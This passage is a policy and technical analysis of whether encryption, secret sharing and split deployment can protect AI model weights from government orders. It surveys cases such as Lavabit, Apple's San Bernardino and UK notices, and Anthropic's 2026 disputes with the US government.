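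Better hardware can close only part of the gap. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes the time needed to send the data as a floor "that no GPU and no batch size can cross". Running a 70-billion-parameter model with SIGMA's method would require sending about 58 GB per token, which takes 46 seconds on a 10-gigabit link. The keys would add another 1.4 TB per pass and take about 20 minutes to deliver.

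Mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic per token, but *SecMoE* (2026) points out that a server that sees which experts a token uses learns something about the customer's text. The simplest fix is to run every expert and secretly keep only the results the token needs. For Kimi K3, that would mean running 896 experts per token instead of 16, or 56 times as many. SecMoE's own protocol secretly selects the right expert's weights, then runs only that expert.

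### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted numbers without messages going back and forth. A toy version, much too weak for real use, shows the idea. The secret key is 1,009. To encrypt a digit, add a small multiple of 10, called noise, and a random multiple of 1,009:

- 2 becomes 2 + 10 + 7 × 1,009 = 7,075
- 3 becomes 3 + 10 + 4 × 1,009 = 4,049

A server without the key can multiply the two ciphertexts to get 28,646,675. The key's owner divides that by 1,009, gets a remainder of 156, and reads off the last digit, 6. But the noise has grown from 10 to 150. If the server then multiplies the product by an encryption of 1, such as 11 + 1,009 = 1,020, the owner gets a remainder of 707. Its last digit is 7, though the right answer is still 6.

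Real schemes have the same problem with noise and deal with it by bootstrapping, a slow operation that refreshes a ciphertext before the noise ruins it. CKKS, the scheme that most encrypted language models use, can only add and multiply, so softmax again needs an approximation. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that nonlinear steps took up more than 70% of the time needed to generate a token. They cut the time for one softmax from 44.1 seconds to 22.2 by switching to another encryption scheme for the division.

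| Model and task | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| GPT-2 small, generate one token | 1 H100 | 544 s | Kanpak and Unat |
| Llama-3-8B, process a 128-token prompt | 1 H100 | About 366 s | Fan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, process a 128-token prompt | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | You and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, process a 128-token prompt | 8 H100s | 25.3 s | You and colleagues |

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest results, using software that divides the work among several GPUs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system 4.51 times faster than an earlier one that took 1,651.9 seconds. Both results cover only reading the prompt. To generate text, most such systems need the customer's computer to help after every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat,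 2026) instead keeps the whole process on the server, which is why even a tiny model takes nine minutes per token. That is 27,000 times slower than a frontier model's normal speed of 50 tokens per second.

*Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) notes that encrypted language models normally keep the weights in plaintext and encrypt only the user's data. This protects the customer's data from the developer, but the developer can still read the weights, and a government can order it to copy them from its server.

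A developer could encrypt the weights too, though multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. Someone would also need a key to decrypt the answers, and the same key would decrypt the weights. Splitting the key among custodians would help only as much as it does for enclaves.

### Training on shares

Parties can also train a model on shares, and researchers have built GPU systems for it. This would avoid the plaintext copy that otherwise exists before the developer divides the weights. But the parties must compute the backward pass and weight updates as well as the forward pass, over far more text.

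FuseFSS took 8.9 seconds to process 64 tokens with LLaMA-7B, or 0.14 seconds per token. At that rate, the forward passes for a trillion tokens of training text would take one pair of GPUs about 4,400 years, and the keys would take up two billion terabytes. Larger batches would be more efficient, and many pairs of GPUs could share the work, but training a frontier model this way would still be infeasible, so a developer would have to train the model normally, divide the weights afterwards and destroy every other copy.

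### Giving each party some of the layers

A faster compromise is to give each party some of the layers in plaintext. Three parties sharing a 93-layer model might each hold 31 layers on their own machines. Each party runs its layers at full speed and sends the activations to the next, so generating an answer takes only a few messages per token instead of thousands.

A party can read the third of the model's weights that it holds. It can't run the whole model with those, but it sees the activations that enter and leave its layers, and these can reveal the customer's text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), which tests attacks on divided models, treats every cut as a place where an observer can collect activations. Dividing a model into three parts instead of two adds a second cut.

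If the first and last parties collude, they have two-thirds of the weights. They also know what goes into the middle layers and what comes out, so they could train replacements for those layers, which would probably cost much less than training the whole model. If all three collude, they can join their parts together.

Hiding the connections between a model's parts can help. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) analyzes a model divided between a trusted party and an untrusted one, and shows that the obvious way of running it doesn't protect the trusted party's part. Its secure version needs preparation before each answer and a carefully chosen split. *PrivaDE* (2025) runs the first part of a model under multiparty computation, gives the middle part to the data's owner in plaintext, and keeps the last part with the model's owner. Some weights and activations leak, but the data's owner still can't rebuild the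 full model. Methods that need less computation have a poor security record. Das and colleagues, for example, cite an attack that recovered weights from systems that relied on shuffling to hide them.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different threat, a participant who collects the parts of the model one at a time. The system it describes keeps changing the parts so that those copied at different times don't work together. Suppose one party multiplies by 2 and the next by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. Changing the numbers to 10 and 0.6 still gives 6, but a thief who copied the 2 before the change and the 0.6 after it would get 1.2. Making such a change every 30 seconds slows inference by 3%.

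The work builds on a proposal for models that many participants train and run together. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) sets the standard that no group should be able to extract a usable copy for less than the cost of training from scratch. Changing the parts over time doesn't meet that standard if a government orders every party to copy its layers at the same moment, because those copies fit together.

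### When the parties receive orders

Secret sharing protects the weights only while too few parties collude or obey orders to recover them. If a government compels one of PUMA's three servers to hand over its data, it gets random-looking numbers, but if it compels any two, it gets the whole model. In a scheme with a dealer, one server may be enough if the government also compels the dealer, who knows the masks. Subtracting the masks reveals the activations, from which the government can solve for the weights.

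Most systems are also designed for parties that follow the protocol, even if they study everything they receive. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems and found that 55 were designed this way, while only four were clearly designed for parties that cheat. A party under orders might send false messages to learn more than it should. As with divided keys, separating the parties gives little protection if the developer controls all of their software.

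The government could leave the weights where they are and order the parties to run the model on its questions. The parties would have more control than custodians of a divided key, who play no part once the model has started. PUMA needs all three servers for every token, so any party can stop the model by disconnecting its server. But the questions are also split into shares, so a party can't tell whether it is helping to translate a recipe or to search a million intercepted emails.

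## What have courts and governments ordered companies with encrypted systems to do?

American courts have ordered an email company to hand over its encryption keys and have ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on an iPhone. The British government has ordered Apple to keep the ability to decrypt its customers' cloud data. A company that holds no key when an American order arrives usually has nothing to hand over, and courts have accepted that. British law, however, lets the government stop a company from adopting a system in which it holds no key.

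### Lavabit's keys

Lavabit was a small email company in Texas with about 400,000 users. On 28 June 2013, a federal court in Virginia ordered it to help the FBI record, in real time, who one of its users was writing to and when. The order did not cover the contents of the emails. The court blacked out the user's name, but papers released in 2016 accidentally showed the email address of Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency shortly before the order.

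The FBI planned to put a recording device on Lavabit's network. Lavabit encrypted its connections with users, so the device would have recorded only ciphertext. The company used the same five private keys for all users. According to the appeal court's later opinion, Lavabit's founder, Ladar Levison, told agents that he was technically able to decrypt the data but didn't want to defeat his own system.

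By mid-July, prosecutors had obtained a subpoena and a search warrant for the keys themselves. Levison offered to collect the one user's data and deliver it after 60 days, for $2,000. The government refused because it wanted the data immediately. It promised that its device would discard everyone else's traffic, but Lavabit would have had no way to check that it did.

On 1 August, the judge ordered Levison to hand over the keys within about a day. He delivered them on 11 printed pages in 4-point type. To use them, the FBI would have had to type in 2,560 characters without a mistake. The judge then fined Levison and the company $5,000 a day until they supplied an electronic copy. Levison did so two days later and shut Lavabit down on 8 August.

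A federal appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in April 2014 on procedural grounds. Lavabit argued that the law on recording communications data didn't require a company to surrender its keys. The judges declined to consider this argument because Lavabit hadn't properly raised it in the lower court, where Levison had at first appeared without a lawyer. The case therefore doesn't establish that a court can demand the keys to a whole service to get one user's data.

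This was compelled disclosure. The equivalent for weights would be an order for one model that grew into an order for the master key to all of them. Envelope encryption gives an AI developer some protection because each file can have its own data key. The developer can unwrap that model's key and tell the court that the government doesn't need the rest. This doesn't protect the developer's best model if that is the one the government wants.

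Shutting down, as Levison did with Lavabit, wouldn't protect weights either. Once Lavabit closed, the FBI had no new emails to read. A developer that handed over its weights and then closed would leave the government with a working model. If it destroyed the weights after receiving the order, it could be punished for contempt or obstruction.

### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that one of them had used for work, but didn't know the passcode. The phone imposed longer and longer waits between wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten.

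On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help. Apple was to provide signed software that would:

- bypass or disable the automatic erasure
- let the FBI submit guesses electronically instead of by hand
- remove any delay between guesses beyond what the hardware required

The hardware needed about 80 milliseconds per guess, so with the software in place, the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in 13 minutes, or all million six-digit ones in 22 hours. The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. The order allowed Apple to tie the software to that phone's unique ID so that it wouldn't run on any other phone.

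The legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In 1977, the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it was, and whether the government needed its help.

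Apple asked the court to cancel the order. It estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software, and argued that the burden would grow as other investigators asked for the same thing. The Manhattan district attorney said his office alone had about 175 locked iPhones. Apple also argued that code is speech, so forcing the company to write and sign a program it considered dangerous would violate the First Amendment. The government replied that any burden resulted from Apple's decision to design phones that investigators couldn't search even with a warrant.

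No court ruled on these arguments. The day before the hearing in March, the government said that an outside party had shown it another way to get the data. A week later, it reported that it had the data, and the court withdrew the order.

Meanwhile, in a New York drug case, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused on 29 February to make Apple unlock an iPhone 5s that ran an older operating system. Apple could extract data from such phones without writing new software, and had done so for investigators many times. Orenstein ruled that the All Writs Act didn't let a court give the government a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant. He also found that the three factors from the 1977 case favoured Apple. The government asked a higher judge to overrule him, but dropped the request in April when someone supplied the passcode. His opinion doesn't bind other courts, but it is useful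 to a developer because Apple won without having to show that it couldn't comply.

The San Bernardino order was an example of compelled alteration. The equivalent for model weights would be an order to write an enclave program that exports the weights and to approve that program's measurement. A developer would find it harder than Apple did to argue that the order was too burdensome. Adding an export function would probably take an engineer less than a day, and changing code can be routine. ByteDance's engineers changed the code of one training run 31 times in a month. An order to retrain a model so that it no longer refused certain requests would take more work to carry out. The developer might also have a better free-speech argument against that order, since the retrained model would write things the developer had chosen not to let it write.

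Tying the software to one device also matters much less for weights. That restriction would have protected every other iPhone, at least until the next order, but an export program that runs just once in one enclave produces a copy of the weights that works anywhere.

In 2016, Apple could also sign any software on its own, which a developer that shared approval of new programs with independent custodians could not do.

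### What a British notice can require

Both American cases began with a particular suspect, but the British government can require a company to prepare for warrants not yet issued. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to build or keep the ability to give access to data. She must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must approve it. The government still needs a separate warrant or authorisation to get anyone's data.

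Under *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, a notice can require a company to deliver intercepted messages within one working day of receiving a warrant. The company may have to be able to intercept up to one in 10,000 of its British users at once, or 1,000 people for a service with ten million. It may also have to remove encryption "applied by or on behalf of" the company, where reasonably practicable, and tell the government about new services it is developing.

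The wording about encryption is ambiguous when an app encrypts a message with a key that exists only on the user's phone. The government can argue that the company applied the protection because it wrote the software, while the company can argue that the user did because the user's device encrypted the message.

Amendments passed in 2024 make it harder for a company to change its systems before a notice takes effect. A company that objects to a notice can refer it back to the Home Secretary for review, and needn't comply with the disputed parts during the review. But Part 9 of the Act, *Miscellaneous and general provisions*, bars it from making any change to the affected services during that time that would reduce its ability to help with warrants.

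The amendments also let the Home Secretary require advance warning of such changes from a company that has already helped with a warrant. Regulations made in 2025 exempt services with 10,000 users or fewer, and bug fixes that don't change what the software is meant to do.

Suppose an AI company with millions of British users plans to move their conversations into storage that only the users can decrypt:

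1. The company warns the Home Office, as an earlier notice requires.
2. The Home Secretary consults the company and gives it a technical capability notice, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval.
3. The company refers the notice for review and has to put the new storage on hold.
4. A technical board considers feasibility and cost, and a Judicial Commissioner considers proportionality. The 2025 regulations allow 180 days for the review, which can be extended only if the company agrees.
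5. The Home Secretary confirms, changes or revokes the notice. Confirming or changing it needs the approval of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Judicial Commissioners.

If the Home Secretary confirms the notice, the company must obey and can't tell its users why it never launched the new storage. The advance warning gives her time to issue a notice that has much the same effect as a veto, though the warning alone doesn't let the government block a change.

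### Apple's two notices

Apple received such a notice in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. The dispute was about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys in its data centres and can answer a warrant.

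In February, the Washington Post revealed the notice. Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain instead of building a way into it. By the end of the month, Apple had challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance powers.

The government asked the tribunal to hide even the fact that a hearing was taking place. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Singh and Johnson (2025) called that "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. On 7 April, they also rejected the government's request to keep Apple's name and the subject of the case secret, though they didn't confirm that a notice existed.

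The tribunal then had the two sides agree on a set of "assumed facts", which neither had to admit were true, so that lawyers could argue in public. That August, Computer Weekly reported that these facts described a notice covering iCloud users worldwide, and ordinary iCloud data as well as data under Advanced Data Protection.

The demand's worldwide scope angered the American government. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced on 19 August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued another notice in September, limited to British users. Privacy International objects in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that outsiders don't know whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. Privacy International and Liberty,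 two campaign groups, have brought their own case alongside Apple's, together with two individuals.

That October, the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan, a surveillance law specialist at University College London, suggested in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* that Apple might have thought it was unlikely to defeat a notice limited to Britain.

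Apple brought a new claim to the tribunal in July 2026. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), by the online community anoni.net, describes two of Apple's arguments. Apple questions whether the Act can be used at all to regulate the security features a company offers. It also questions whether the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its purpose requires.

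On 19 November 2026, the tribunal publicly confirmed for the first time that the Home Secretary has given Apple a technical capability notice, though the notice's contents remain secret. The government had argued that confirmation would damage national security. The judges didn't accept this, partly because they inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief newspapers about the notice, as the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains.

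The secrecy has applied unevenly, according to a letter from two members of the US Congress cited by the three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). The members wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but not Congress.

Nobody has yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements, so if the current one dates from September 2025, it will run until September 2027. As of 21 November 2026, new users in Britain still couldn't turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users could keep it for the time being because Apple hadn't set a deadline for turning it off.

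*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that Apple appears to have effectively complied with the notice by withdrawing the feature. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help investigators. On that description, the government doesn't need Apple to build anything, as long as Apple keeps its own access.

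The counterpart for weights would be a notice requiring a developer to remain able to export them. The developer could still use enclaves, guards and two-person rules against thieves. But it couldn't give independent custodians the power to refuse a release, or destroy the administrative cards, as Apple did for its hardware security modules. It also couldn't tell its customers or investors about the notice.

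### Do these laws reach an AI developer?

Most of these laws are about communications, so a law may cover an AI company's chatbot without covering its weights.

| Law | Does it cover a company that runs a chatbot? | Could it reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| All Writs Act (US) | Yes, if the company is closely enough connected to the case | Possibly, in support of a valid warrant or other order |
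| CALEA (US) | Probably not | No |
| Section 702 of FISA (US), as amended in 2024 | Very probably | Probably not |
| Technical capability notice (UK) | Very probably, if it has users in Britain | Possibly, through a warrant to interfere with equipment |

CALEA, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, requires American telephone and broadband companies to build networks that police can wiretap. A carrier has to decrypt a customer's communications only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it, so a carrier that gives customers an encryption app but never holds their keys doesn't have to decrypt their calls. The law also doesn't authorise police to require or prohibit particular designs for a carrier's equipment.

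This is close to the opposite of the British approach, but an AI developer can't rely on it directly. CALEA exempts "information services", which almost certainly include chatbots, so its duties and protections don't apply to the developer. Even if the encryption rule did apply to weights, it wouldn't excuse a developer that had encrypted them itself and held the key. The developer could still cite CALEA, as Apple did, as evidence that Congress had chosen not to regulate the design of such systems.

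Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the American government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A secret court approves the programme as a whole, not each target. The companies must provide the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed and keep the collection secret. The law covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which describes a chatbot service well. In 2024, Congress extended it to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

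The government could probably use section 702 to obtain a foreign user's conversations with a chatbot. The model's weights are different because they aren't a foreign target's communications. A government lawyer might argue that running the model over intercepted messages counts as "assistance", but the assistance has to be for collecting communications, and the model would be analysing messages already collected.

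The British definitions are broader. *Miscellaneous and general provisions* counts a company as a telecommunications operator if it offers people in Britain a service that helps them create, manage or store communications sent over a network. A communication can pass between a person and a thing and can consist of any kind of data, so a customer's exchange with a chatbot easily fits the definition. A company that only trained models for its own use probably wouldn't count as an operator.

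Whether a notice could cover the weights depends on the warrants it supports. Warrants to intercept messages would be little help in obtaining weights. But British agencies can also get warrants to interfere with equipment, for example by hacking a computer, and the 2018 regulations describe the purpose of these warrants as obtaining communications, equipment data "or any other information". Weights on a server are information in the ordinary sense, but no court is known to have accepted this reading, and the government would still have to show that taking a company's model was necessary and proportionate.

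The Act lets the Home Secretary sue a company outside Britain to enforce notices about interception or communications data, but not notices about equipment interference. Google DeepMind is based in London, so this limit wouldn't protect it.

The Act's national security notices may be a better fit. They let the Home Secretary make an operator in Britain provide services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively, unless the main purpose is something that requires a warrant. In the United States, the Defense Production Act, which deals with industrial supply, might be a more natural basis for demanding a model than any surveillance law.

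### Has "we cannot" worked as a defence?

Being unable to comply has worked well as a defense against American orders to disclose data. Signal answers subpoenas with only the dates an account was created and last connected, and Microsoft can't supply a recovery key that a customer never stored with it. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Rylander* (1983) that someone accused of civil contempt may defend themselves by showing that they are presently unable to comply, though they must produce evidence of this.

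Neither Lavabit nor Apple tested that defence. Levison admitted that he could decrypt the data, and Apple never denied that it could write the software, but both argued that a court had no right to make them do it.

American courts generally don't excuse people who make themselves unable to comply with an order after learning of it. A developer that divided its key among custodians before any legal demand arrived, for documented security reasons, would be in a much stronger position than one that did so just after receiving a subpoena.

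In Britain, the defence is weaker. Section 43 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, *Duty of operators to assist with implementation* (2020), excuses a company served with an interception warrant from any step that isn't reasonably practicable. But for warrants to interfere with equipment, section 128 adds that if the company has received a technical capability notice, "practicable" steps include everything it could have done if it had obeyed the notice. The same rule applies to requests for communications data. If a company deletes a copy of a key that a notice required it to keep, and a warrant then arrives, the law treats the company as though it could still decrypt the data, even though it can't.

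British law can therefore forbid a company from building a system that leaves it unable to comply, at least on the government's reading of the Act. Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary has to consider whether compliance is technically feasible and what it would cost, but she doesn't have to let the company choose a design that makes compliance impossible. The 2027 hearing should show whether the tribunal agrees with that reading.

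Human rights law may limit such orders. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case about Telegram, the European Court of Human Rights found that forcing a service to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, because it risked weakening the encryption for every user. That reasoning would be hard to apply to weights, because exporting a model exposes the developer's property rather than millions of people's private conversations. The developer would have to rely on weaker protections for property, or argue that someone might steal or misuse the government's copy.

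The United States has no general law against building a system that its maker can't open. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein drafted one in April 2016, soon after the San Bernardino case, but it never passed. It would have required companies that received a court order to provide data in readable form or give whatever technical help was needed to make it readable. Critics of such proposals point out that criminals could download an encrypted app made in another country. A similar law for frontier models would be easier to enforce, because only a few companies can train them and training requires data centres too large to hide.

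## Can a government order a developer to run a model instead of handing it over?

A government probably can order a developer to run a model, and enclaves and divided keys would do little to stop it. In February 2026, the American government threatened to use a Korean War-era law to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without limits on their use. The government blacklisted the company instead, so no court ruled on whether it could force Anthropic to comply. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to do the opposite and cut off foreigners' access to the company's two newest models.

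### Why protecting the weights doesn't help

Consider again the ministry that wants a model to search a million intercepted emails for likely protesters. Suppose the model runs in enclaves, five custodians share its key, and the enclaves can send out only 1.6 kilobytes per second, as in RAND's example for level 4.

To obey the order, the developer opens an account for the ministry and raises its request limit. The ministry's software submits each email with the same question, and the model answers "yes" or "no". Because the model is already running, the custodians aren't involved, and the enclaves' attestations don't change. At four bytes each, the million answers total 4 MB, which the enclaves can send in 42 minutes.

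The protections still control who can copy the weights or change the program, but this order is about who may query the model. On most services, that depends on an entry in the developer's customer database.

An order to run a model still gives a government less than an order to hand it over:

| | Order to hand over the weights | Order to run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The developer can't see what the government does with its copy | The developer may be able to see the questions |
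| Reversibility | The government may keep a copy even if a court cancels the order | The developer can close the account, but the government keeps the answers |
| Developer's control | None over the copy | It can monitor the use, and can stop it if it accepts the penalty |
| What the government can alter | Everything, including the model's refusals | Only its own questions and instructions, unless it gets a further order |

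Running the model also takes longer than copying a file and involves more of the developer's staff, so outsiders are more likely to hear about it. But a developer that has used confidential computing to hide customers' questions from itself can't tell what the ministry is doing.

### The February ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, a federal trial court, described what happened next in her 27 August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

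Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't address the surveillance AI makes possible.

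On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, treating Claude as too dangerous for the government to use and cutting Anthropic off from government work. Or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

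Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

### What the Defense Production Act could require

Hegseth's second threat amounted to compelled operation, since Anthropic would have had to supply Claude on the government's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analysed the threat the day after the meeting. Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

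The Act lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. If they used it for AI, the government would get the same service as everyone else, but sooner. That would be enough for the ministry's million emails if the developer's ordinary terms allowed the work.

The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, so its limits are largely untested.

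The answer depends largely on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. Some agencies believe they can make companies supply things those companies don't ordinarily make. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who argues that Congress would need to grant that power clearly. By default, the regulations under the Act let companies reject an order for something they don't supply.

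| Demand | What changes | The government's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the government first | The queue | Well established |
| Drop the contractual limits | The terms of sale | Disputed, but the Act's broad wording helps |
| Retrain the model to remove its refusals | The weights | Weaker, because the result looks like a new product |

The government could argue that Claude without the contractual limits would be the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't offer anyone a version without them. The regulations also let a company refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, though the Commerce Department can override this. Rozenshtein thought that neither side was sure to win, but that the wording about conditions arguably favoured the government.

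Retraining would be harder to justify. The government could cite the Defense Production Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. However, under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when the government claims vast powers from an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court recently used this doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would still start from a stronger position than the FBI had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly lets it compel production, unlike the All Writs Act that the FBI relied on.

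Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question. If choosing how to train a model is like editing a newspaper, the order would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. A developer would struggle to make the same argument about contractual limits, since the model would give the same answers without them.

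An order to hand over the weights would also raise the question of whether the developer was being made to supply a new product. A developer that only sells access through its own servers could argue that it doesn't supply weights. That argument would be weaker if the developer had already installed its models on other companies' machines, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

Disobeying an order under the Act can be a crime. Rozenshtein therefore expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary block. Getting one might take days. In that time, the government could ask the model many questions, and the developer couldn't take back the answers if it later won.

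The threat may also work even if the government never issues an order. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work. The extension of the Act then in force ran through September 2026, so the government could use the Act after that only if Congress renewed it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth instead carried out his first threat, the supply chain designation. A designation can put great pressure on a company to agree to the government's terms, though it doesn't require the company to run anything. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full restrictions stood.

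The designation rested on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The first law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the law covers covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms doesn't make a company an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with the company.

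Lin had already blocked the designation provisionally in March, and the government had appealed. That appeal was on hold while both sides waited for the federal appeals court in Washington to rule on the second law.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. He also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

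The majority didn't think Anthropic had bad motives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors.

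On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Unless the court overturns the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, despite the Californian decision.

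### What Anthropic could do after delivery

The Pentagon had worried that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence before the Northern District of California showed that once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the deployed copy. The government didn't dispute this.

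Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's questions. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the software that produced them couldn't block anything. Judge Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

If the Pentagon had used Claude Gov to monitor Americans, Anthropic might never have found out. If someone had told Anthropic, the company could have sued for breach of contract or declined to supply the next version.

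An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but the Pentagon still cited the question as a reason not to trust Anthropic.

In April, the appeals court in Washington asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic answered that it had no access once the Pentagon had deployed Claude. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber", a phrase Bot Mutiny quotes.

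The two points are compatible because Anthropic had no control over the copy it had delivered but a great deal of control over the next one, which a military customer will need if it wants to keep up with its rivals.

In a similar arrangement, OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to press reports, it physically delivered the weights that year. A government with a working copy on its own machine doesn't need to order the developer to run the model. The developer can still set terms in a contract, but it can't enforce them by closing an account.

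### An order to stop

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

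Anthropic could do this because it controls who may use the models on its service. The same control would let it obey an order to run them for the government. It had no such control over the copies of Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems.

The government didn't publish the legal basis for the directive. Rozenshtein thought it was probably export control law, under which the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. How well the law fits depends on what the government was trying to control:

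- **The weights:** These fit best, because they are the technology itself. But customers of an online service never receive them, so the rule would mostly affect foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the model.
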